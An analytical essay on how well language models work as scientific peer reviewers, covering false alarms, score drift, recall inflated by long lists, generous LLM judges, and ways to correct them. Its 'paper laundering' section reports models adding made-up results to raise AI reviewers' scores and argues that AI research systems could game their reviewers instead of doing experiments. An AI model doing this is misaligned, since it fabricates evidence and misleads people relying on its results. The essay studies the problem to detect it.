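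A panel of models may be more useful for finding errors than for reaching a verdict. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a test with ten errors planted in each of ten psychology papers. Different models tended to catch different errors, so pooling their reviews was a good strategy. But the test didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviews are pooled. If each of eight models independently objected to 20% of sound papers, at least one would object to 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of them. A majority vote would avoid this, though in Mahmud's hardware tests the vote of three models only matched the best single model.

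Human reviewers can also come to make the same errors if they consult the same model. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) concludes that human reviews of the same paper have already become somewhat less independent, in content as well as wording. For this reason, *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests that a journal may do better to show an AI assessment to only one of its reviewers.

### Whether a model repeats its own verdict

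The same model can also give a paper different scores on different runs. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study published in October 2026 by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. Models reviewed 200 ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

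Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test, although Voss treats failing it as serious. If a model gave its usual score 94.4% of the time on every paper, all ten runs would match for only 56% of papers (0.944¹⁰). Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, and a one-point change matters mainly for papers near the threshold.

Other models' scores vary more between runs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each model review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. This error is mostly random, so averaging repeated runs reduces it. Averaging ten runs would cut Gemini's standard deviation to about 0.4.

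Repeating a review can't correct an error the model makes every time. A model that gave every paper a 2 would be perfectly consistent, but its scores wouldn't help a chair choose between papers. Replacing a model can also change verdicts far more than running it again. When Guo repeated the reviews of about two dozen papers with the same version of Claude Opus, one paper crossed the line between accept and reject. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 moved 15 of 22 papers across that line.

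### What would settle the question

Hamroun's test has no human reviews of the same manuscripts, written under the same instructions, to compare with the models' verdicts. Guo has registered tests of whether models' ratings and rankings predict ICLR 2027's decisions, which the conference will announce on December 16, 2026. Guo's tests will avoid the risk that models remember the outcomes, but they will measure agreement with the conference's decisions, not whether the papers are sound.

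In a decisive test, independent specialists would first check the main results of each paper, ideally by rerunning the analysis. Each paper would then have a sound version and a version with one serious planted flaw. Human referees and models would review a random mixture using the same form and instructions, and no reviewer would see both versions of a paper. Each would recommend for or against publication and give the main reason. If a model wrote 200 reviews of sound versions and 200 of flawed ones, the margin of error for each group would be about seven percentage points on a rate near 50%.

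The reviewers should also have the data and code, because even a reviewer with good judgment can miss a flaw that leaves no trace in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers from automated research systems, some with hidden methodological failures. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, compared with 81.5% when they included records of how the systems had done the research.

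False alarms would be the hardest part to measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of models to decide which planted errors each review had caught and which of its criticisms were false. On one astrophysics paper, a researcher agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions about whether a review had caught an error. But the panel that judged false criticisms was less reliable, and no human checked its decisions. Specialists would therefore have to check objections to the sound versions, since some objections might identify real faults that everyone else had missed.

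The researchers should then compare people and models at the same rate of false alarms, for instance by setting each reviewer's threshold so that it objects to 20% of the sound versions. If models still object to more of the flawed versions than people do, and for the right reasons, they are harsh mostly because they normally use a lower threshold for objecting. If they object to only slightly more than 20% of the flawed versions, changing the threshold won't help, because they can barely tell flawed versions from sound ones.

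## How tests of automated reviewers reward long lists of criticism

Researchers often rate an LLM reviewer by its recall, the share of faults in a reference set that the reviewer mentions. Adding an item to a review can raise recall but never lower it, because a wrong or trivial item doesn't cancel a match. A reviewer that criticizes everything will therefore do well on such a test, even if its judgment is poor.

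### How length raises recall

Suppose a human referee made a particular point about a paper, and each item in a model's review has a 20% chance of matching that point, independently of the other items. The model misses the point only if none of its items match. With *n* items,

recall = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 67% for five items, 89% for ten and 98% for 18. The reviewer with 18 items looks far better than the one with five, but its items are no better.

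Twenty percent is a high chance for a single item. If the chance is only 5%, recall rises from 23% with five items to 60% with 18, a larger proportional increase than at 20%.

### Recall against human reviews

Żurawicki and colleagues measured the recall of five models, meaning the share of the weaknesses raised by human referees that each model also raised. GPT-5, which writes the longest lists of weaknesses, had the highest recall.

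| Model | Weaknesses per review | Recall | Chance per item that would give this recall | Share of the model's weaknesses that match a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 93% | 23% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.93 | 84% | 23% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.06 | 77% | 19% | 68% |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 73% | 19% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 70% | 24% | 70% |

The chance per item is the value of *p* that solves recall = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the average length of a model's lists. It is almost the same for GPT-5, which has the highest recall, and DeepSeek-V3, which has the lowest, so length alone could explain the entire gap between them. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and treats items as independent, which they aren't. It also underestimates OpenReviewer's chance per item, because a few very long lists raise its average length more than its average recall.

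GPT-5 also had the highest share of weaknesses that matched a human one, so its extra items did resemble things that referees say. But many of them matched the same point, with an average of 2.35 weaknesses listed by GPT-5 matching each human weakness. Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 splits referees' observations into finer pieces.

The test for a match was also lenient. A small language model judged whether one text contained "at least one substantive piece of information" from the other, so two complaints about the same experiment could count as a match even if they objected to different things.

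Kim and colleagues found that one model's lead over a human reviewer depended on how strictly a match was defined. When two items only had to concern the same part of a paper, the model's review covered 64% of a referee's items, and a second human's review covered 44%. When the items also had to make the same complaint, the figures fell to 27% and 26%.

Żurawicki and colleagues report how long each model's lists are and note that longer lists are more likely to cover each human point, but they don't correct recall for length. They can't count false alarms, because a weakness that no referee mentioned may still be real. They also give no recall for a second human referee, so it's hard to say whether a recall of 93% is high. They treat it as a sign that the revised papers in their sample are close enough to the versions the referees read, but long lists and lenient matching could produce it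 even if the versions differed.

### Recall for planted flaws

Planted flaws avoid some of these problems, because a vague complaint is unlikely to match a specific error. Biswas and colleagues built one such benchmark, SPECS, to test the review system they had used for AAAI's 2026 conference. They had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors into the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one per altered copy. An LLM judge credited a review only if the review explicitly identified the error and the judge could quote the passage that did so. People checked 40 of these decisions and agreed with 39.

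For the single-prompt baseline in the table, a model wrote a review in one step, without the full system's five stages. Two people checked a sample of the planted errors to see whether a referee should report them.

| Kind of error | Caught, single prompt | Caught, full system | Sampled errors that both checkers found worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (problem, claims and contribution) | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
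| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The full system's advantage comes from more than the length of its reviews. Each stage caught more errors of its own kind than any other stage did, which suggests that the specialized prompts and tools help to find particular faults. But Biswas and colleagues didn't correct for review length, run the system on unaltered papers, or count false alarms. A system that questioned every equation would therefore get full marks on SPECS for catching the wrong ones.

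SPECS also rewards nitpicking directly. The two checkers agreed that nine of the 35 sampled errors were too minor for a review, and they disagreed about another four. A referee who caught every error worth reporting and left out the rest would therefore score between 63% (22/35) and 74% (26/35). The full system's recall of 64% falls in that range, while a reviewer that reported everything would score 100%. The sample is small, but that 64% doesn't mean the system missed a third of the important errors.

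Errors of significance concern a paper's place in earlier work. The stage responsible for them caught 53% of these errors, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%. This drop lowers the system's recall, but it improved the reviews if the system left those errors out because they were minor.

### Counting precision as well

A test can discourage padding by also measuring precision, the share of a reviewer's items that are good. Kim and colleagues do this in PeerReview Bench, the benchmark they used to compare shorter and longer lists. Its LLM judge rates each item on the specialists' three criteria (correctness, significance and evidence), so a valid point can count as good even if no referee made it. Recall covers only the human items that the specialists rated good on all three criteria, so a model gains nothing by repeating a referee's trivial complaints.

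The benchmark combines the two measures into an F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only if both are high. Kim and colleagues used it to compare their own reviewer with two public services, Stanford Agentic Reviewer and OpenAIReview.

| System | Limit on items | Items per review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | None | 11.08 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7 |
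| OpenAIReview, with Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.64 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9 |
| Their own, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.73 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| Their own, with GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Their own, with GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 |

A longer list can be as precise as a shorter one. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five items to 15, recall rose by 16 points and precision didn't fall. Under the lower limit, 3.60 items gave a recall of 26.6%, which by the earlier formula implies that each item had about an 8% chance of a match. If the extra items had been just as likely to match, 7.35 items would have given a recall of 47%. The actual figure was 42%, so the additional criticisms were nearly as likely as the original ones to match what good referees say.

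A longer list doesn't guarantee high recall. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.7's results with a limit of five items imply 86% recall from 18.64 items. OpenAIReview, which uses the same model, reached only 41% with that many, less than Stanford's service did with 11. The two Claude systems work differently, so this isn't a clean test of length. But OpenAIReview's extra items clearly raise recall less than independent attempts to match a referee's points would. They must often repeat one another or make points the referees didn't raise.

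The F1 score still depends heavily on how much a model may write. Kim and colleagues tested twelve models with the limit of five, and GPT-5.4 came tenth. With a limit of 15, it scored higher than any of the twelve had with five. A ranking by F1 therefore partly reflects the limit the researchers chose, and a model can look like a poor reviewer because the limit stopped it early.

Precision is a percentage, so it also doesn't show how many poor items an author has to read. Stanford's service and OpenAIReview have almost the same precision, but OpenAIReview produces about eight poor items per paper (18.64 × 0.424), while Stanford's service produces about four and a half. GPT-5.4 with a limit of 15 produces one poor item for every three papers. These figures all assume that the LLM judge is right about which items are poor.

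### When a language model judges the reviews

The judge in PeerReview Bench is much more generous than the specialists were. Three of the models in the benchmark also wrote reviews that the specialists rated, so their results can be compared:

| Reviewer | Good items, according to the LLM judge | Good items, according to the specialists | Share of poor items that the judge must have accepted, at least |
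|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 60.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 53.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 50.2% | 6% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the specialists' ratings are correct and that the judge accepted every good item. For GPT-5.2, 40% of all items were poor, and the judge must have accepted poor items amounting to 28.9% of all items, or 72% of the poor ones. The benchmark has 78 papers and the specialists' study had 82, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a few papers can hardly explain a gap of this size.

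Such a judge barely penalizes padding. If a model adds five worthless items to a review with five good ones, true precision falls from 100% to 50%. But if the judge accepts all the good items and 72% of the worthless ones, measured precision falls only to 86%.

The judge also inflated some models' scores more than others. It ranked the three models in the same order as the specialists did, but with wider gaps. The specialists put GPT-5.2 about ten points ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude three points ahead of it, while the judge put them 36 and 22 points ahead.

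Kim and colleagues checked their candidate judges against the specialists. On 908 items that two scientists had each rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, and the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the published agreement figures imply that each scientist called about 89% of these items correct, so a judge that approved every item without reading it would have agreed with them about 89% of the time.

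A model judging a review may also accept criticisms because it would have made them itself. Kim and colleagues compared items from different reviews of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs from two different models made the same criticism, versus about 3% of pairs from two human referees. A judge built on a similar model probably shares the reviewer's blind spots. A model that lacks the information that CERN keeps certain data internal will criticize the missing data as a reviewer, and will have no reason to reject that criticism as a judge. This is an inference from the overlap, since Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the judge favoured points that models tend to raise.

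There is some evidence that automated judges respond to the way models write. Żurawicki and colleagues used an evaluator called RevUtil to rate how specifically each weakness listed in a review referred to the paper. Even among reviews that cited no figure, table, section or equation, weaknesses listed by models averaged 2.38 and those listed by humans averaged 1.94. They suspect that the evaluator may give higher scores for regular structure and explicit phrasing, whether or not the reviewer engaged with the paper.

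There is less evidence about the effect of length itself. Żurawicki and colleagues warn that LLM judges may favour longer texts, but they don't test this on reviews. King and Worthington controlled for style by restyling human reviews, but not for how much a review covers. A direct test would give a judge three versions of the same review: the original, one with wordier explanations of the same points, and one with added trivial points. If the judge rated either longer version higher, its ratings would be unsuitable for comparing reviewers that write different amounts.

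### Agreement among AI reviewers

AI reviewers agree with one another a great deal, which can look like reliability. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar these lists were, with 1 as the maximum. When they compared only the weaknesses and questions in reviews of the same paper, the average similarity was 0.66 between two human reviews and 0.84 between two AI reviews.

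AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and "limited analysis of failure modes and" appeared in GPT-5.1's reviews of 10%. Questions and complaints like these fit almost any paper, so they will sometimes match a referee's point by chance, and a reviewer that includes enough of them will raise its recall.

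Much of this similarity probably comes from using only two models with one fixed prompt. Among real ICLR reviews that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for the other reviews. Across all 75,800 ICLR reviews, the AI-generated ones were only slightly more similar to each other than the other reviews were. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. AI-generated reviews were also longer, and among reviews of similar length the figure drops to about 54%.

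The two models also agreed with each other on scores more than human referees did. In the 60-paper sample, the correlation was 0.49 between the two models' scores, 0.14 between human referees' scores, and 0.15 between models' and humans' scores. As with panels of models, this agreement doesn't make the scores more informative. On 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. Papers often had more human reviews than AI ones, which helps the human average. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were 80% and 75%.

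### Higher scores without new research

If an automated reviewer's score matters, authors have a reason to write for it. Baumann and colleagues tested how easily this works, using a procedure they call "paper laundering":

1. An AI reviewer reviews and scores the original paper.
2. A second model receives the paper's source text and the review, with instructions to address every weakness and aim for a score of 10.
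3. The AI reviewer scores the rewritten paper.

The rewrite costs about 25 cents, and nobody runs new experiments or checks the result. The researchers tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Rewrites by GPT-5.4 raised scores more than those by the older GPT-5.1. Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewing models tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, but Claude's scores also rose.

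Most of the changes were stylistic. In an average paper, the rewriting added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It added about 34 emphatic words, such as "robust", and removed 23. The researchers also read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. In one, the model had added a section of made-up accuracy figures for different settings of the method. In another, it had added a theorem without a proof, and in a third, a section that answered the reviewer's questions in general terms.

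Baumann and colleagues conclude that authors can raise AI scores by changing a paper's style without improving its science. Their experiment doesn't fully separate style from content, because the prompts also told the model to add missing content, and it sometimes made that content up. If a reviewer complains that a paper lacks an experiment and then accepts invented results for it, that is a worse flaw than favoring confident prose. Some of the gain may also be deserved, since clearer writing improves a paper and no human referees scored the rewritten versions.

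The danger is greater for AI systems that do research. Biswas and colleagues note that such systems already write papers, generate critiques of them and revise the text. This is the same loop as paper laundering, except that a research system can also run experiments. Suppose its reviewer lists ten weaknesses, three of which call for new experiments. The system could run them, which may take hours of computing, or it could soften a few claims and add a paragraph of explanation for a few cents. If the system keeps whichever version scores highest and the reviewer can't tell the difference, the cheap revision will usually win. A longer list of weaknesses gives the system more chances to raise its score this way.

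This is an inference, because Baumann and colleagues rewrote each paper only once per combination and didn't study a research system. A demanding reviewer could also have the opposite effect if it inspected the code and experimental records, because a long list of criticisms might then push the system to do the missing work.

The same concern applies to measurements of progress. Yamada and colleagues found that their Automated Reviewer rated papers higher when newer underlying models wrote them. Newer models may well do better research, but part of such a trend could come from greater skill at satisfying a reviewer, since GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 even when neither did any research. Yamada and colleagues compared their reviewer's decisions with real ICLR decisions, but a reviewer that judges ordinary submissions well may still misjudge papers that a system has revised to raise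 their scores.

Researchers could test whether higher automated scores reflect better research by letting a system revise its papers for several rounds against one automated reviewer, then asking specialists to rate the first and last versions without knowing which was which. The specialists would need the code and experimental records to detect invented results. If the automated scores rose but the specialists' ratings didn't, the system would have learned to raise its scores without improving the research. A second language model would be a weaker check than the specialists, since Claude also gave higher scores to papers that OpenAI's models had rewritten.

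## What corrects for excess criticism

A correction for one kind of excess criticism may do nothing for another. Limiting a review's length can remove trivial points, but the remaining points may still be false. Checking every point against the paper won't help with a model that rejects nearly everything. Further training on human reviews can bring a model's scores close to those of human reviewers, but outsiders can't retrain the leading models, while the other corrections work with any model.

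### Removing minor points

The simplest filter is a limit on the number of items, but it can also remove good criticisms, as it did when Kim and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to five items. The limit also stays the same however many faults a paper has. Five items are too few for a paper with eight serious faults, and a model that treats the limit as a quota will pad its review of a paper that has only one serious fault.

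Ranking the items by importance avoids this and keeps every item. An author could read the five most important points first and open the rest only if interested. But ranking helps only if the order is right, and the evidence on whether LLMs can do this is mixed. Phan and colleagues found that LLM reviewers put critical flaws first about as well as people do, though their measure couldn't detect small differences. Biswas and colleagues list prioritizing issues as a weakness of AAAI's system that still needs research, but consider excessive length easy to fix.

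A second model can also do the filtering. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comments on human-written reviews. One of its models deletes the system's comments that are superficial or nitpicky, and that model's prompt defines these terms with examples.

Examples could also show a model what a field accepts. Written rules, such as the one NeurIPS has for theory papers without experiments, could go in the model's prompt. But many norms are unwritten. For example, a specialist would have had to tell GPT-5.2 that CERN doesn't normally release its full statistical models. Some norms are also bad, so a model that follows them all will overlook real problems. It may be safer for the model to report a problem even when a norm excuses it, but label it as accepted practice in the field. Nobody seems to have compared the same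 model's reviews with and without this kind of guidance.

### Checking criticisms against the paper

False criticisms have several causes. *TADDLE* (2026), a tool for detecting deficient AI-written reviews, distinguishes ignorance of the field, false statements about the paper, questions the paper already answers, and faulty reasoning. Rereading the manuscript can expose a false statement or an unnecessary question. It is less likely to expose ignorance of the field, because the model checking the review may lack the same knowledge.

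AAAI's system critiqued its own draft in this way before revising it. Another automated check then flagged problems, which a person inspected. Survey respondents still thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely than human ones to contain technical errors. The main test compared the whole system with a single prompt, so we don't know how many errors the self-critique removed.

Checks that use outside tools have clearer results. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* introduces Skepthical, a system that retrieves cited papers, tests equations with algebra software and recalculates numbers with code. The researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also ran each reviewer on clean copies and measured what share of its flags were clearly false.

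| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | False flags, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with Skepthical's instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with a one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |

Skepthical combined high detection with few false flags, only about three in astrophysics and four in machine learning. However, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge every reviewer's mathematical flags, which accounted for half of all false flags. If the module makes a mistake while reviewing, it may approve the same mistake while judging. The false-flag rates also exclude vague or debatable criticisms, so they don't measure how much nitpicking the reviews contain.

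Automated reviewers may skip a check unless it is compulsory. The coding agent Claude Code could download cited papers but never did. Skepthical was required to download them, and it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with at most 26.7% for any other reviewer. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

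### Reading the paper more carefully first

Teo and colleagues try to prevent false criticisms before the model writes its review. Their Multi-Layered Review system separates the main text from the appendix, which a smaller model summarizes. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4, then works through the main text in three steps:

1. It outlines the paper's main ideas.
2. It reads in more detail, noting the evidence for each point and any weaknesses.
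3. It combines its notes with the appendix summary, and optionally a literature search, to write the review.

The summary is meant to stop the reviewing model from asking for something the appendix already contains. It should also reduce criticism of the appendix, because the model never sees the full appendix.

Multi-Layered Review is good at finding planted errors. The researchers inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers and had each system write several reviews of each copy. When a contradiction affected a main claim, at least one of Multi-Layered Review's four reviews caught it more than 70% of the time, about four times the rate of the best older system. Part of this advantage came from the underlying model, since one older system improved a lot when the researchers switched it to Claude Sonnet 4.

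Real errors were harder for the system to detect. For papers withdrawn by their authors, it identified the stated reason for withdrawal 16% of the time, or 26% under a looser definition of a match, compared with 9% and 18% for the best older system.

To compare scores, the researchers had GPT-4.1 infer a score from the text of each review. Multi-Layered Review's scores correlated with human scores at 0.45 for NeurIPS 2024, 0.43 for ICML 2025 and 0.59 for ICLR 2025. The AI Scientist's reviewer reached 0.33, 0.44 and 0.54, so Multi-Layered Review was clearly ahead only at NeurIPS. Multi-Layered Review also gave 50 rejected papers an average score of 6.4 out of 10, which suggests that careful reading doesn't correct leniency.

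These results don't show whether the system makes fewer false criticisms, because both error-detection tests left out the appendix summary and neither counted false alarms. The closest evidence comes from 38 sessions in which researchers used the full system on their own papers. They agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they responded to (68%), compared with 92% of the strengths. Researchers may reject valid criticism of their own work, so fewer than 32% of these criticisms could be false. The three steps may not need to be separate, because a version that combined them into one prompt performed about as well for a third of the cost.

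### Comparing new papers with control papers

If a model is about equally harsh on every paper, its users can correct for this without changing the model. They can run it with the same prompt on control papers of known quality and compare each new paper's result with those results.

Suppose specialists have confirmed that 100 control papers are sound and another 100 are seriously flawed. A harsh model scores them from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

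| Model's score | Sound controls | Flawed controls | Chance that a new paper with this score is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 23% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 11% |
| 5 or more | 20 | 5 | 6% |

The last column assumes that 20% of new submissions are flawed. For a score of 4, the chance is

0.2 × 0.20 / (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

This model gives a 4 out of 10 to sound papers twice as often as to flawed ones. A new paper with a 4 is therefore less likely to be flawed than the average submission, even though the score looks like a reason to reject. If the model scored every paper one point lower, the controls' scores would also fall by a point, and each paper's chance in the last column would stay the same.

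Each model needs its own controls. In Hamroun's study of 200 published articles, one model recommended major revision or rejection for every article and another for 17.5%. An editor learns nothing from that recommendation when the first model makes it, but could learn something from the second model's if that model makes it more often for flawed papers. With 200 controls, the 17.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but with 20 controls the margin would be about 17 points.

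The controls should also be as similar as possible to the new papers. Peer review usually improves articles before publication, so the originally submitted versions make a fairer comparison. If users average several runs for each new paper, they should do the same for the controls. They also need to rerun the controls whenever the model changes, since a new version can be far harsher, as Guo found with Claude Opus.

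Calibration can't remove a bias that varies from paper to paper. Suppose the model takes a point off any paper with a long appendix. A sound paper that would have scored 4 now scores 3, and its estimated chance of being flawed rises from 11% to 23%. A model that is harsher on one field than another causes the same problem.

Separate controls for each field and appendix length would reduce these biases, but only the ones users had thought of. Five fields and two appendix lengths, with 100 sound and 100 flawed papers for each combination, would require 2,000 papers. Reviewing them would cost less than $2,000 at AAAI's price per paper. Finding enough papers whose soundness specialists have confirmed would be much harder, and conference decisions are a poor substitute because committees often disagree.

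Calibration also requires scores that respond to quality. When *PaperAnchor* removed all experiments and tables from papers, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Claude Sonnet by about 2.5 and Claude Haiku not at all. No set of controls could make Haiku's scores distinguish those papers from the originals.

Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure in a working review process. The best sign that it could help comes from Guo's small tests of two GPT models, in which the models' estimates of where papers ranked were more informative than the ratings they gave.

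### Errors that several models share

Calibrating each model separately doesn't remove the errors that models on a panel share. Mueller's team tried six remedies, including making the panel more diverse, pointing out weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and discouraging models from conforming to one another. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scoring.

Work outside peer review suggests why combining different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. A panel of each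 company's best model may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

Discouraging conformity can't remove errors that the models all make before they read each other's reviews. Showing them weaknesses they missed gives them new information, but they may still misjudge how much those weaknesses matter.

Voting has the same limitation. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which examines models that compare AI systems' answers, found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also describes a study in which, when all twelve models made the same choice, people agreed with it only 60.6% of the time.

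Human reviews may help more than another model would. Newsroom America describes a rejected conference paper from Mueller's study. All nine AI decision-makers recommended accepting it after reading AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews instead. This is one case, and the conference had based its decision on those same human reviews. Mueller's team considers AI reviews useful for raising concerns but recommends keeping a person involved in scoring.

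### Using models without asking for a verdict

A conference can avoid a model's poorly calibrated verdicts by not asking it for scores or recommendations. AAAI's 2026 AI reviews contained neither, and 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, while 20.2% did not. But the people who decided which papers advanced could read these reviews, and a long list of weaknesses can influence a decision even without a score. Every paper in the full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed decisions.

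At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues used a model to comment on human reviews instead. They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. An hour after a referee submitted an eligible review, the system compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper might already answer, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms or have access to the referee's scores. Only the referee and the program chairs could read the feedback, and the referee could ignore it.

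| Reviews | Number | Average change in length, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected for feedback | 22,364 | +7.0 |
| Selected for feedback | 22,467 | +21.0 |
| Received feedback, referee did not update | 13,915 | +2.1 |
| Received feedback, referee updated | 5,031 | +80.3 |

Of the referees who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent no feedback on reviews it classified as well written. Referees updated at least 22.4% of all the reviews selected for feedback, still more than twice the control rate.

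The reviews grew by only about 14 words on average. The 80-word increase applies to referees who chose to revise, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The system asked referees to clarify their existing points, so most of the extra words probably explain those points more fully, though a word count can't confirm this. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the updated reviews clearer and more informative. Authors and referees also wrote more in the later discussion, and referees who received feedback were more likely to change their scores afterwards.

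This approach could reduce false criticism in human reviews by showing referees where the paper already addresses their objections. But it can't point out faults the referees missed, and finding those is the main benefit of having a model write its own review.

### Balancing false alarms against missed faults

Any filter will remove some valid criticisms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the longer instructions reduced GPT-5.5's flags on clean machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, but clearly false flags fell only from 12 to 9, so most of the lost flags were not clearly false. Yet GPT-5.5 caught more planted errors with these instructions, so a model that makes fewer criticisms can still be better at finding some kinds of fault.

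A low rate of false alarms can also mean that a reviewer hardly looks for errors. With the one-sentence prompt, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags on clean astrophysics papers were clearly false, but the model caught only 36.7% of the planted errors.

How strict a filter should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a criticism has a chance *p* of being valid, reporting a valid one brings a benefit *b*, and reporting a false one does harm *c*. It is worth reporting if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or

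*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

For an author revising a draft, finding a real fault might be worth ten times the trouble of dismissing a false one. The threshold for showing a criticism is then a 1/11 chance that it is valid, so even one with a 10% chance is worth showing. The system should rank its points and mark the ones it has checked, but delete few of them. Authors will still tolerate only so much criticism. In the trial of Multi-Layered Review, users who found the reviews harsher tended to find them slightly less helpful. The threshold should also be higher at a journal that requires authors to answer every point in writing.

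A false criticism may do much more harm if it can block publication. If wrongly rejecting a sound paper is three times as bad as catching a flawed one is good, the threshold for acting on a criticism rises to a 75% chance that it is correct. A model used this way needs compulsory checks, a threshold set with control papers, and a person who confirms the stated reason for each rejection. These safeguards will let some flawed papers through, so human referees still have to look for faults the model didn't report.

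An extra review for a committee falls between these uses. It makes sense to withhold the score and separate the few points that could change the decision from those meant only for the authors. The committee can then disregard a weak criticism if someone has time to check it.

A model that grades AI-written papers must give a score, so its users need to calibrate it with control papers that include AI-written work. This calibration will fail if the system that writes the papers learns to raise its scores without doing better research, because its new papers will no longer resemble the controls. The graders would then need new controls and access to the code and experimental records.
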